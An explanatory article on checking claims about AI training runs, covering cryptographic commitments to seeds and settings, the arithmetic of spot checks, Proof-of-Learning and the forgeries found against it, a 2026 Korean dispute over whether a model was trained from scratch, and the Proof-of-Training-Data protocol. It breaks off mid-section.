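# Committing in advance to random seeds and hyperparameters so that claims about AI training can be checked

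## What a seed and a list of settings fix, and what a commitment adds

A company that trains an AI model usually says which data and how much computing power it used, and whether it started from somebody else's model. Outsiders can rarely test these statements, because a finished model is a very long list of numbers with little readable trace of its origin. One proposed remedy, taken from cryptography, is for the developer to fix the settings of the run before training starts, including the random seed (the number from which the program derives all its chance decisions), and publish a short code computed from them. The developer later discloses the settings. A verifier, who may be an auditor, a regulator, a customer or a rival government, then checks that the settings match the code and reruns some of the training to see whether it reproduces the recorded result.

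### How a training run proceeds

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights. The program takes a batch of examples from the training data, measures how badly the network predicts them, and computes the gradient, which shows how to change each weight slightly to reduce the error. The optimizer, the part of the program that applies the gradient, then adjusts the weights, and the process repeats with the next batch. Most optimizers also keep running averages of earlier gradients, so the state of a run usually includes these averages as well as the weights. From time to time the program saves a copy of that state, called a checkpoint.

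In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) trained a small language model with 124 million weights. The run took 18,000 steps, with 491,520 tokens (words or pieces of words) in each batch and a checkpoint saved every 1,000 steps.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) write a single training step as a function f that takes the weights θ, the optimizer state s and the batch d, and returns new weights and a new optimizer state. Any seeds the step needs are part of s or d, so f is deterministic. A run is a long sequence of these steps, and anyone with the starting state, the batches and f could in principle recompute the whole run or any step in it.

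The apparent randomness comes from a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic program that stretches a seed into a long stream of random-looking numbers. The same seed always gives the same stream. A training program draws on it in several places:

- the starting weights;
- the order in which the examples arrive;
- dropout, a technique that switches off a random part of the network at each step so that the network does not lean too heavily on any one part;
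- sampling, such as random alterations to the examples or, when a model trains on text it has generated, the choice of each word.

In the protocol of Choi and colleagues, one seed determines both the starting weights and the data order, through two publicly known generators. A verifier who has the seed can regenerate both without doing any training and compare them with what the developer reported. This check takes little compute and by itself stops a developer from passing off hand-picked starting weights as random ones.

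### The settings a rerun needs

A seed determines a program's random draws only in combination with the code that uses it. Adding one random draw near the start of the program shifts every later draw from the same stream. The record therefore has to include the code and the hyperparameters, which are the settings that people choose and the program does not learn. At a minimum, these are the network's architecture, the error measure, the optimizer and its constants, the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) and its schedule over time, the batch size, the number of steps and the dropout rate.

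*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) gives a longer list, which includes the code that splits text into tokens, the versions of the compiler and numerical libraries, the type of chip and the network between chips. Hatta also distinguishes the seeds from the random numbers a run draws, which depend on how the system schedules work across many machines. In a large run, a single seed may therefore not determine the random numbers, and the developer has to record the generator's state on each machine. A verifier who wants to start partway through the run needs that state too, so a checkpoint in *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) contains the weights, the optimizer state, the batch order and the state of the random alterations to the data. Even a complete record does not guarantee identical digits on a rerun, because hardware can add the same numbers in a different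 order and round them differently.

### Which claims people want to check

The training claims at stake fall into a handful of kinds:

- The developer used certain data, for example a licensed corpus or a set of safety examples.
- The developer did not use certain data, such as the questions of the test on which the model scored well.
- The run consumed a stated amount of computation.
- The model started from random weights and not from a copy of another model.
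- A reported score came from one planned run and not from the best of many (choosing the luckiest seed is called seed grinding).

The EU AI Act already requires some of this information. Under *Annex XI*, providers of general-purpose models must document the architecture, the training methods and key design choices, the type and provenance of the data, and the computation used. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Later that month, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission had written to more than 30 companies.

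However, the annex produces only descriptions. It does not mention seeds or checkpoints. An official who doubts a description can request more documents or access to the model, but neither amounts to recomputing the run. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists verifying training data and computing workloads among the field's unsolved problems.

### Commitments, salts and dates

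A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope left in full view. It must be *hiding*, meaning that nobody can learn the contents from the published value, and *binding*, meaning that the person who made it cannot later open it to show different contents.

Commitments are usually built from a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a digest of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, gives 256 bits, or 64 characters in hexadecimal notation. Changing one letter of the file gives an unrelated digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same digest. Binding depends on this being hard, and Liu and Sharma explicitly assume it in their security proof.

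Suppose a developer settles on 18,000 steps, a batch of 491,520 tokens, a learning-rate schedule and so on, and picks the seed 2,718,281,828. The developer also draws a long random number, the salt, and publishes

c = H(settings, seed, salt).

The developer keeps the three inputs private during the run, then gives them to the verifier, who computes their hash and compares it with c. Increasing the seed by just one would have produced an entirely different hash.

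The salt is needed because seeds are short. A 32-bit seed has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values, and a single graphics card computes billions of SHA-256 digests a second. A competitor who knew or guessed the settings could hash them with every possible seed and find the match within seconds. Even with 10,000 plausible lists of settings, trying every combination at 10 billion digests a second would still take only a little over an hour. A random 256-bit salt creates too many combinations to search.

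*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes signed records that tie a model file to its data, code, environment and settings, and lists the random seeds and chip type as items to store in hashed form. If a developer hashed either item alone and without a salt, the hash would conceal almost nothing.

For a commitment to be binding, the format has to guarantee that different inputs never give the same string. If the program simply joins the numbers, batch size 512 with seed 7 and batch size 51 with seed 27 both become "5127", and the developer can later claim to have committed to either pair.

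A developer will often want to disclose one item out of many, such as a document or checkpoint. A Merkle tree makes this possible. The developer hashes every item, then repeatedly hashes the digests in pairs until only one remains, the root. Publishing the root commits the developer to all the items. To show that one item was among them, the developer reveals it together with the neighbouring digest at each level, and the verifier recomputes the path to the root. For a million items, that takes 20 digests, or 640 bytes. Nguyen and colleagues have the developer publish one root for the checkpoints of each epoch (one pass through the data). *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes publishing a root for the dataset alongside a digest of the starting weights, a hash of the settings and a public seed.

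A commitment also needs a date that outsiders can trust. The developer can post it to a public ledger, have a timestamping service sign it, or deposit it with an archive. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026), a preregistered machine-learning experiment, used an archive. Its author hashed 38 files, including the code and the script that would decide the verdict, and Software Heritage stored a snapshot on 11 September 2026, before the author drew the master seed. The author made a second deposit, with the seeds and the expected file hashes, before training began.

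Such a date shows that the files existed by 11 September, but not that training had yet to start. A dishonest developer could train first, commit to the settings that worked, and then announce the start of the run. To prevent this, the developer can be required to mix public randomness into the seed, meaning a value that nobody could have known before a certain moment. A run that uses this seed cannot have started before then.

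### What a commitment leaves open

The checks described so far establish only what the developer wrote down and when, not how the model was trained. A developer can commit to one list of settings, train with another, and reveal the first list, and the digest will still match. To show that the committed settings produced the model, somebody has to rerun at least part of the training, or the developer has to supply a zero-knowledge proof, which is a cryptographic proof that a computation was correct that reveals nothing else about it.

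Committing in advance makes a rerun informative. Nguyen and colleagues point out that two honest runs from different starting weights produce different, equally valid models, so a verifier who retrains from scratch has no single correct answer to compare with, and a mismatch can occur even if the developer was honest. Once the developer has committed to the starting state and the sequence of batches, a short stretch of training has one correct result, apart from rounding, and a clear mismatch is evidence against the developer's claim.

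A government could afford to rerun only a sample of the training it audits. Rerunning all of it would be more thorough, but Choi and colleagues reject this as a routine because the government would have to spend as much on computation as all the audited developers combined.

### The arithmetic of spot checks

Suppose the verifier replays each step of a run with probability p, independently of the others, and the developer has falsified k steps. A single false step escapes with probability 1 − p, and all of them escape with probability (1 − p)^k. The verifier therefore catches at least one with probability

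1 − (1 − p)^k.

| False steps (k) | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 300 | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |

The formula does not include the length of the run. In the 18,000-step run described above, replaying 1 percent means replaying about 180 steps, and a developer who faked 300 steps, under 2 percent of the total, would escape detection about one time in twenty. Nguyen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a verifier who draws a fixed number of segments at random. If a share s of the run's segments is fabricated, each draw misses the fabricated segments with probability 1 − s. With a tenth of the run fabricated, 30 draws give a 96 percent chance of detection.

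These figures hold only if the scheme meets three conditions. First, the developer must not know which steps the verifier will replay until the record is final, or it could falsify only the other steps. Second, the developer must not be able to start over secretly after a draw that includes false steps. With 100 false steps and p at 1 percent, a dishonest developer passes 37 percent of the time, so three attempts would usually be enough to pass once. Third, replaying a false step must always expose it. If rounding noise forces the verifier to accept results that don't match exactly, and a replay exposes a false step only half the time, the chance of detecting cheating with 300 false steps drops from 95 percent to 78 percent.

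The table also suggests which claims suit this method. A developer who substitutes a different corpus has to falsify thousands of steps and will almost certainly be caught. The claim that certain data played no part in training is much harder to check, because a single undisclosed batch makes it false and spot checks are very unlikely to catch one false step at any practical p. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their verifier will almost surely miss a change to a few data points and that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. Spot checks also cannot detect a run that the developer never declared.

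### Why a fair chance of detection can be enough

Cryptographers normally want an attacker's chance of success to be negligible, and 5 percent is far higher than that. The case for accepting such odds dates to 2007, when Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* described a type of party between the two usual models. A semi-honest party follows the rules but tries to learn more than it should, while a malicious party will do anything. A covert adversary will cheat only if it expects not to be caught. Aumann and Lindell thought this fairly described many companies and governments with a reputation to lose.

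Their definition uses a deterrence factor, ε, which is the minimum probability that a party who attempts to cheat is detected. This probability has to be measured per attempt, because a party that cheats on one occasion in a hundred cannot be caught more often than that. The definition does not guarantee that cheating fails. Their basic protocol prepares two copies of the scrambled computation and has an ε of one half. Preparing ten copies raises ε to nine tenths.

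Choi and colleagues apply this model to AI developers, whom they expect to lie about training data only when the lie will probably go unnoticed. How large ε must be to deter a developer depends on the stakes. If a successful cheat is worth G to the developer and exposure loses it L, a developer who weighs only expected gains and losses will refrain when εL exceeds (1 − ε)G. If the only loss is the maximum EU fine of 3 percent of turnover, a 10 percent risk of detection deters only cheats worth less than about a third of one percent of turnover. A 95 percent risk deters cheats worth up to 57 percent of turnover. A developer caught cheating would also lose reputation, so the real deterrent is probably stronger.

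Aumann and Lindell acknowledge an obvious weakness in their covert adversary model, which is that nobody can assume a party will always put avoiding exposure first. The model doesn't cover a developer or state that needs to succeed only once and doesn't much mind being found out afterwards. Discovering such a party's fraud later is worth little, so the verifier has to replay enough of the training, and finish early enough, to stop the trained model from going into use.

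## Proof-of-Learning: training records that left the seed and data order free

In 2021, a group centred on the University of Toronto made an early attempt to turn a training run into evidence. *Proof-of-Learning*, by Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, proposed that the developer keep a detailed record of the run and give it to a verifier, who reruns parts of it. The developer commits to nothing in advance. The verifier takes the starting weights, the data and the order of the batches from the record, so the developer is free to choose them, which limits what the record can prove.

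### A test designed for stolen models

Jia and colleagues designed Proof-of-Learning for two situations. In one, somebody steals a model, and a court has to decide which of two parties trained it. In the other, a company spreads its training over machines it does not control and wants to know that each did its share. Both require checking whether a party did the computation that leads to the weights. The paper therefore defines a scheme as secure if, on average, checking a record takes no more computation than training and forging one takes at least as much.

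The thief here has the final weights, the architecture, the settings and the training data, but lacks the run's random choices: the seed, the starting weights and the make-up of each batch. Jia and colleagues treat these choices as a secret that builds up during training and that only the real trainer can produce. The seed works like a password and does not constrain the developer.

The Proof-of-Learning paper calls a forgery an "honest spoof" if it costs at least as much as training, because someone who stole the model would gain nothing by it. This definition fits claims about how a model was trained badly. A developer that wants to hide that it trained on pirated books, or started from a rival's model, has already paid for the run and owns every checkpoint, and it might gladly pay again for a clean record.

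### The record and the tolerance test

The record contains:

- the weights, saved every k steps;
- the index of every example in every batch;
- a signature of those examples, so that the developer cannot swap the data later;
- the settings, such as the learning rate and the optimizer.

When training ends, the developer encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes it with a timestamp or on a public ledger. This prevents a thief from copying the record or claiming an earlier date. Publishing the record also commits the developer to it, but only after the run, when the developer already knows the outcome.

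The verifier first checks the starting weights. If they came from another model, that model needs a valid record of its own, and so on back to a random start. If the developer claims a random start, the verifier uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether each layer's weights plausibly came from the stated distribution. In the experiments, the test rejected the weights of a small network after seven training steps on average, and those of a larger one after a single step, when both still did little better than guessing.

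However, the test checks only that the starting weights look random. Many sets of weights pass, and the developer can choose among them. The test can also reject honest developers. With a 1 percent threshold on each of 20 independent layers, honestly drawn weights fail on at least one layer about 18 percent of the time, unless the verifier corrects for the number of tests. If the developer committed to a seed in advance, the verifier could regenerate the exact weights, which would prevent both the false alarms and choosing weights after the fact.

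Next comes segment replay, in which the verifier reruns only the steps between two checkpoints. It loads the recorded weights W(t), trains on the next k recorded batches and obtains W′(t+k). The segment passes if

d(W(t+k), W′(t+k)) ≤ δ,

where d is a distance between two lists of weights and δ is the tolerance. The tolerance allows for rounding differences between runs, which also rule out simply comparing hashes of the weights.

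Jia and colleagues calibrate the tolerance δ against d_ref, the distance between two models trained independently on the same data with different starting weights and batches. The tolerance must be larger than the error of an honest replay and smaller than d_ref.

To save computation, the verifier replays only the Q largest updates in each epoch. Jia and colleagues reasoned that honest training tends to produce small updates, whereas a forger who takes a shortcut has to make a large update somewhere.

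### The numbers from the experiments

The group trained two image classifiers, ResNet-20 on the CIFAR-10 dataset and the larger ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. Each dataset has 50,000 small training images. Each run used batches of 128 images and lasted 200 epochs of 390 steps, or 78,000 steps in all.

When the verifier replayed single steps of the ResNet-20 run, the largest error was about 0.001 of d_ref. When it repeated the whole run with the same starting weights and batches, the error was 0.955 of d_ref, so an honest rerun ended almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would. Restricting the software to deterministic operations cut the error to 0.569 of d_ref, but training required much more computation and accuracy fell by more than one percentage point. Replaying short segments, each from a recorded checkpoint, keeps these errors from accumulating.

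One checkpoint per epoch was enough to keep the error well below d_ref. Developers commonly save that often anyway, so Jia and colleagues concluded that the record need not take extra storage. But with only one segment per epoch, a verifier who checks the largest update in every epoch has to rerun all 78,000 steps. Ten checkpoints per epoch would cut the verifier's minimum work to a tenth and require the developer to keep 2,000 copies of the weights. Those copies would take up about 2 gigabytes for ResNet-20, which has 270,000 weights, and 400 terabytes for a model with 100 billion weights stored at two bytes each.

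Jia and colleagues also tried to fool their own test. In one experiment they joined two unrelated stretches of genuine training, leaving a single false step between them. That step was about as long as d_ref, so checking the largest updates exposed it at once. A verifier who replayed 200 steps at random would have found it only one time in 390. They also tried to reconstruct a run backwards from its final weights, but this saved no computation and ended in starting weights that failed the statistical test. They could not prove that working backwards always takes at least as much computation as training, and stated it as a conjecture.

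### Two assumptions that failed

In August 2021 Zhang and colleagues published forgeries that passed the test with less computation than training requires. All seven people who had proposed the scheme then re-examined it with Congyu Fang. Their paper, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), reported that the earlier forgeries worked only when the verifier chose lax settings, such as segments of 100 steps and a tolerance of 10 percent on CIFAR-100. The group's own forgeries did not need lax settings and took almost no computation.

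One failed assumption was that genuine updates are much larger than the fixed tolerance δ, which the test did not enforce. When the updates in a record are tiny compared with δ, the verifier's rerun matches the record to within δ whatever the data were. Forged records passed even when Fang and colleagues set δ at 0.008 of d_ref and let the verifier replay every update. More spot checks cannot help against such records, and lowering δ doesn't solve the problem because honest records then start to fail.

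The selection rule rested on the assumption that the largest updates represent the others. But a dishonest developer writes the record and so can influence which updates are largest. With Q set to 5, the forger always got the verifier to check five genuine updates in each epoch and miss the false ones. Jia and colleagues had noticed this danger in 2021 and suggested adding random checks. Random checks usually miss a single false jump, however, so a careful verifier would check both the largest updates and a random selection.

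For the tolerance, Fang and colleagues suggest a threshold that shrinks with the update. If g is the recorded update and g′ the verifier's, the segment passes only when

‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖).

This also limits the angle between the two updates, to at most 60 degrees when α = 1. Unrelated updates would almost always exceed that limit, because two unrelated directions in 270,000 dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart. In the group's experiments, this rule stopped every forgery known at the time. Fang and colleagues also proved that a smallest workable threshold exists for any desired acceptance rate of honest steps. They could not say how to find it, because the noise depends on the developer's hardware and software.

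### Several histories for the same weights

Even if the verifier could check every step perfectly, the record would prove only that a certain sequence of steps leads to the final weights, and another sequence might lead there too. Proof-of-Learning assumes that knowing the final weights does not reduce the computation needed to find a sequence that leads to them.

This is false for simple models. If the training problem has a single best solution, as in convex optimization, anyone who trains for long enough arrives at the same weights from any starting point, so many different records are valid. Deep networks have many possible end points. Fang and colleagues trained ResNet-20 repeatedly, varying only the starting weights and the sampling of the data, and the average distance between the resulting weight vectors was 71.5. For comparison, the weight vector of one such model has a length of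 55.5.

They then tried to steer a new run towards an existing model. None of the training images produced an update that moved the new model closer to the target, either at the start or after 200 epochs, so reordering the images was unlikely to work. Artificial data did no better, because updates that moved the weights towards the target tended to worsen the ordinary training objective. Fang and colleagues believe that nobody can currently produce a fully valid record for a deep network with less computation than training takes. But they conclude that nobody can yet prove the scheme secure, because a proof would require answers to open problems in learning theory.

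These experiments suggest that a thief would struggle to fake a training record, because the thief has to find a training path to a model that somebody else trained. They are less relevant to a developer making claims about its own model, because the developer already knows a real path and only needs to change its description. If the developer can wait until after the run to state the starting weights, the data or the data order, a successful replay doesn't show that the recorded run took place, or that it was the only run.

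Fang and colleagues recommend relying more on cryptographic commitments, starting with the data. A developer who has committed to every batch has to invent any false data before submitting the record, without knowing which steps the verifier will check. This is an improvement, but in their proposal the developer still commits after training.

### Proof-of-Training

Chang, Jiang and colleagues wanted to make the search for forgeries more systematic. Their *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2024) covers the same ownership disputes but assumes a stronger thief, who has the model, the training data, the algorithms and even the seed.

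They classify forgeries by whether the forger tampers with the training program or the data, and by whether the forger works forwards or backwards. A forger can work forwards by choosing the program and data and then running them to get checkpoints, or backwards by making up the checkpoints and then looking for a program and data that seem to explain them.

| | Tampered program, real data | Fabricated data |
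|---|---|---|
| Forwards | The program secretly uses the target model to guide the run | Little reason to try: more risk of detection and no saving |
| Backwards | The program has almost the same effect whatever the data | A danger mainly when the verifier may not see the data |

The forgeries that exploit a fixed tolerance belong in the lower left cell. In both cells of that column, the checkpoints depend less on the data than they would in an honest run, and Chang and colleagues use this to detect forgeries. Their verifier takes a stretch of the recorded checkpoints and constructs artificial data that would have produced a similar stretch. It then trains new models on the artificial data and measures their accuracy on real test examples. The artificial data should be useful for training only if the checkpoints came from an honest run. The claimant whose record gives the highest average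 accuracy wins. In the paper's experiments with standard networks and datasets, the scheme withstood the forgeries that had broken earlier schemes.

This could help a court choose between two claimants. But an auditor usually has only one developer's record, and so would have to decide what accuracy is good enough. The method also cannot support claims about particular data, because the verifier never sees the training data and only tests whether similar data could have produced the checkpoints. Chang and colleagues check the starting weights with the same kind of statistical test that Jia and colleagues used.

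The assumption that the thief knows the seed is realistic for any scheme in which the developer eventually discloses it. Once several people know the seed, knowing it doesn't show who trained the model, so the verifier has to check who committed to it first.

### Claims that data were never used

The freedom to rewrite a record matters most when the developer makes a negative claim, for example that a certain book was never in the training data. A related claim is that the developer has performed machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of certain examples from a finished model, perhaps after a deletion request.

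A model with one weight shows the difficulty. Suppose it predicts its weight, w, for every example, and its error on an example x is ½(w − x)². The gradient for that example is w − x, and the gradient for a batch is w minus the batch's average. The batches {2, 6} and {3, 5} both average 4, so they change w by the same amount. A developer who trained on the first batch can record the second instead, and a replay will produce exactly the same weight. Neither the weight nor the replay can therefore show whether the developer used the number 6.

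Thudi, Jia, Shumailov and Papernot took up this problem in 2021 in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. They wanted a definition of unlearning that an auditor can check against the procedure the developer followed, because the weights alone do not reveal which data produced them. Fang and colleagues give the same reason for having the developer sign the data used at each step.

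In a large network, it is much harder to find two different batches that produce exactly the same update. Under plain gradient descent, two batches of equal size do so only if their examples' gradients at the current weights have the same sum. If the gradients of all the examples in the dataset are linearly independent, meaning that no gradient is a weighted sum of the others, then two different batches can never have the same sum, and an exact forgery from the existing dataset is impossible at that step. This condition can hold only if the network has at least as many weights as the dataset has examples, as is the case with 270,000 weights and 50,000 images. The argument also fails if an example's gradient depends on the rest of the batch, as it does with batch normalization, which ResNets use.

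The developer might invent new data instead. Fang and colleagues doubt that this would work for an arbitrary update, because a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255, while an update to ResNet-20 consists of 270,000 numbers that can vary continuously. Neither they nor Zhang and colleagues got such a forgery to work. However, a batch of 128 images contains 393,216 adjustable numbers, more than the update does, so counting dimensions doesn't rule the forgery out.

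A verifier can allow a tolerance, δ, instead of requiring an exact match. Replacing one image in a batch of 128 changes the average gradient by 1/128 of the difference between the two images' gradients, which is usually much less than a whole update. Jia and colleagues suggested the average size of a few updates as a possible value for δ. A tolerance that wide would accept an otherwise accurate record with the disputed image missing, even if the verifier replayed every step. It would be adequate for detecting the substitution of a whole dataset, but nearly useless for showing that one document was absent.

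Committing to the data and their order before training solves part of the problem. The developer can no longer respond to a complaint by producing a second training history for the same weights, because that history will not match the published digest. Making the data order depend on public randomness drawn after the commitment would also stop a developer from training in secret and then committing to a false history.

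Neither measure deals with the tolerance. A developer can commit to a dataset that leaves out a disputed document, train on that document in place of another, and rely on the verifier to attribute the small difference to rounding. Preventing this requires a much tighter comparison, ideally one in which every digit must match.

### A record produced after an accusation

A dispute in South Korea in January 2026 shows how much a training record can help when nobody committed to anything beforehand. The government was funding five teams to build national AI models and required them to train the models from scratch. KoreaTechDesk reported that the science ministry judged this by evidence such as random starting weights and a complete, traceable training history. One entry was Solar Open 100B, a language model with 100 billion weights from the start-up Upstage.

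On 1 January Ko Suk-hyun, head of another start-up, Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage had derived its model from GLM-4.5-Air, made by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, he had found 96.8 percent similarity in some sections of the models' LayerNorm weights, which scale the signals passing through each layer.

Upstage responded the next day. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, showed training logs and checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government, while some 2,000 others watched online, Digital Today reported. The training curves showed that the error started high and fell gradually over three months, while test scores rose. One would expect this pattern from random starting weights, since a copy of a trained model would normally start with a much lower error.

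Kim also argued that because the LayerNorm weights make up only 0.0004 percent of the model, the other 99.9996 percent was completely different from GLM. That doesn't follow, because Ko's comparison covered a tiny part of the model and gave no information about the rest.

Better evidence came from the accuser. In *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, Sionic AI explained that LayerNorm weights are mostly positive and cluster around a common value, so that almost any two models look alike by cosine similarity, the measure Ko had used. Correlation removes the common average and compares only the pattern of ups and downs. For the layer in which each pair looked most alike, the figures were:

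| Pair of models | Cosine similarity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3, which another developer derived from it | about 1.0 | about 1.0 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE, an independent Microsoft model, and Solar Open | about 0.99 | 0.01–0.02 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and GLM-4.5-Air | about 0.99 | 0.01–0.02 |

Solar Open thus resembled GLM no more than the unrelated Microsoft model did. Ko had apologised by 3 January. Sionic AI withdrew its earlier technical conclusion and added that LayerNorm weights alone are not enough to determine whether one model derives from another.

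Ten outside specialists then reviewed the technical reports and training logs of all five teams, according to The Korea Times's *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). On 15 January the ministry announced that Upstage would advance to the next round. It disqualified Naver Cloud, whose model used ready-made open-source components for images and sound without retraining them from new random weights. Digital Today's *'From scratch' debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project* traced the image component to Alibaba's Qwen. The origin of Naver's component was fairly clear, and the dispute was over what "from scratch" should mean.

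The analysis that refuted the accusation used only weights that anyone could download. Upstage's record made its account more plausible, and the short notice counts in the company's favour, since one day leaves little time to fabricate three months of logs. But a developer who expected the question could fabricate a loss curve in advance. The press accounts mention neither a digest published before training nor an outsider replaying any part of the run. If Upstage had committed to its seed before training began, the reviewers could have regenerated the starting weights exactly, replayed the first segment, and searched the later checkpoints for a sudden jump towards another model.

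## Deriving the seed from the dataset: the 2023 Proof-of-Training-Data protocol

In 2023 Choi and colleagues proposed a protocol for what they called Proof-of-Training-Data, which means convincing a verifier that a particular dataset produced a particular set of weights. The protocol derives the random seed from the training data, so the developer doesn't get to choose the starting weights or data order. If the developer later claims to have used different data, the starting weights and data order won't match that claim.

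### Uniqueness and faithfulness

The developer trains on a dataset D* and ends with weights W*. It then gives the verifier a training transcript, which contains the dataset D it says it used, the settings M, and a series of checkpoints from the starting weights W₀ to W*. In a valid protocol, the verifier must with high probability both accept an honest transcript and reject any transcript that names a dataset other than D*. Neither probability can reach 100 percent, because hardware noise varies between runs and the verifier checks only a sample.

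The verifier must be able to reject forgeries from anyone with a feasible amount of computing power. This includes developers willing to pay for a second training run, whom Proof-of-Learning did not cover.

In the preprint of their paper, Choi and colleagues name two conditions that a protocol has to satisfy:

- *Uniqueness*: the developer cannot find a second dataset that would also lead to W* if somebody honestly trained on it.
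- *Faithfulness*: if the checkpoints could not have come from training on the stated data, the verifier can detect this.

Without further rules, uniqueness fails, because a developer could claim that the run started at W* and took no steps, and a verifier would find no errors in the arithmetic. The protocol therefore has to limit which runs are acceptable, and it does so by deriving the seed from the dataset. Faithfulness depends on other tests, in which the verifier looks for traces of the data in the checkpoints and reruns suspicious segments of training. Choi and colleagues don't prove that either condition holds, because they think the theory of deep learning is too immature. They collect the known kinds of forgery and show that their tests detect them.

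### From the data to the seed

The seed s is

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ s_rand),

where H is a public hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, and ∘ means joining strings end to end. The developer proceeds as follows:

1. It lists the examples in some initial order and hashes each one.
2. It joins the digests, adds s_rand, a 32-bit number of its own choice, and hashes the result to get s.
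3. A public generator, G_r, stretches s into the starting weights W₀. The settings M specify how to scale the raw random numbers.
4. Another public generator, G_p, turns s into a permutation of the dataset, which is the order in which the run must use the examples.
5. The developer removes the last examples in that order and never trains on them. They become the validation set, a sample of unseen text for later comparisons.

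The developer can choose the number s_rand freely, which allows several experiments on the same data but also makes seed grinding possible. The validation set needs to be chosen at random because a developer who could pick it might choose unusually difficult text, which would make almost any other text look familiar to the model by comparison.

The verifier can recompute the seed from the digests, without the data. Choi and colleagues suggest building the seed from a Merkle tree, so that the developer can reveal only the examples the verifier needs.

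In the protocol, the initial weights W₀ depend on the seed s, and s depends on every training example, so the dataset had to be complete before the run could begin. Because the computation enforces this order, the protocol doesn't require the developer to publish a commitment before training. A published digest would add a date, which this construction doesn't provide.

### What happens when one bit changes

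Suppose a developer trained on a pirated book and later wants to report the same dataset with a different book in its place. The new book has a different digest, so the formula gives an unrelated seed, which produces unrelated starting weights and an unrelated data order. The recorded W₀ doesn't match the new starting weights. In a run with 18 segments between checkpoints, an example also has only a 1 in 18 chance of landing in the same segment under both orders, so about 94 percent of the examples would be listed in the wrong segment.

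To argue that the developer can't search for a more convenient substitute, Choi and colleagues treat H as a random oracle, an imaginary function that gives a fresh random answer to every new input and repeats its answer when the input repeats. If H behaved like this, a developer looking for two datasets that produce similar starting weights or orders could do no better than guess and check. Guessing would almost certainly fail, because the chance that a random order puts even 100 chosen examples into the same 18 segments as before is about 1 in 10¹²⁵.

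Choi and colleagues acknowledge that no real program is a random oracle, and they leave finding a better-founded replacement to others. The random-oracle assumption is common in applied cryptography and seems to be among the safer parts of the scheme.

The same construction blocks forgeries made from invented data. To invent a batch that pushes the weights in a chosen direction, a forger has to know the weights at that point in the run. But those weights depend on the data order, which depends on the seed, which depends on every example, including the invented ones. The preprint mentions that a forger might get around this with examples that push the weights the same way from almost any starting point, but nobody currently knows how to make them.

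Choi and colleagues argue informally that a developer is unlikely to find a permitted seed that leads back to W*. Reordering the units in a hidden layer, together with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes, and a layer of 100 units has about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orderings. Neither training nor the usual random starting weights favour any ordering, so a run is as likely to end at one reordered version of W* as at any other. If these versions are mostly far apart, a random start has almost no chance of finishing near a chosen one.

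That last condition is an assumption that fails for models with a single best solution. It can also fail for a small network trained on a dataset in which every correct answer is zero. The verifier can test it for a particular model by shuffling the final weights and measuring how far they move.

### Reading the data order from the checkpoints

The verifier needs evidence that the run followed the prescribed data order, because a correct seed doesn't prove that the developer trained on the dataset it was derived from. Replaying the whole run to check would take too much compute.

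Choi and colleagues found that evidence in a side effect of training. A model is briefly better at predicting text it has just seen than comparable text it hasn't. They define the memorization of an example d at weights W as

M(d, W) = (average loss on the validation set) − (loss on d),

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. They then look at the jump in this value from the checkpoint before a segment to the checkpoint after it. If the validation loss stays at 3.20 while the loss on some example falls from 3.21 to 3.12, its memorization rises from −0.01 to 0.08, a jump of 0.09. On average, memorization peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trains on an example and then slowly fades.

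To test the order, the verifier finds the median jump across the whole dataset and counts how many examples from the claimed segment exceed it. If the claimed order were unrelated to the run, each example would exceed the median with probability one half. Getting 60 or more out of 100 would then have a probability of about 3 percent, which is weak evidence. But by pooling all segments, the verifier can identify the order even if the effect is faint in any one example. Getting 1,080 or more out of 1,800 would happen by chance about once in 10¹⁷ tries.

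The test shows only which segment an example belongs to, not its position within it, so the developer has to save at least two checkpoints per pass through the data.

### A ceiling on skipped data

A developer may have trained on only part of the data it reports, for example to save money or to claim that it used safety data when it didn't. The verifier can estimate κ, the largest share of the data in a segment that the developer could have skipped.

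It first takes the jumps of the validation examples and finds a low cutoff, say the 10th percentile. By definition, 10 percent of the validation examples fall below it. Examples that the model has just trained on rarely do. Skipped examples should behave like validation examples, because the model has seen neither. If F stands for the fraction of a group that falls below the cutoff, then

F(segment) = κ · F(validation) + (1 − κ) · F(trained) ≥ κ · F(validation),

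and therefore

κ ≤ λ = F(segment) / F(validation).

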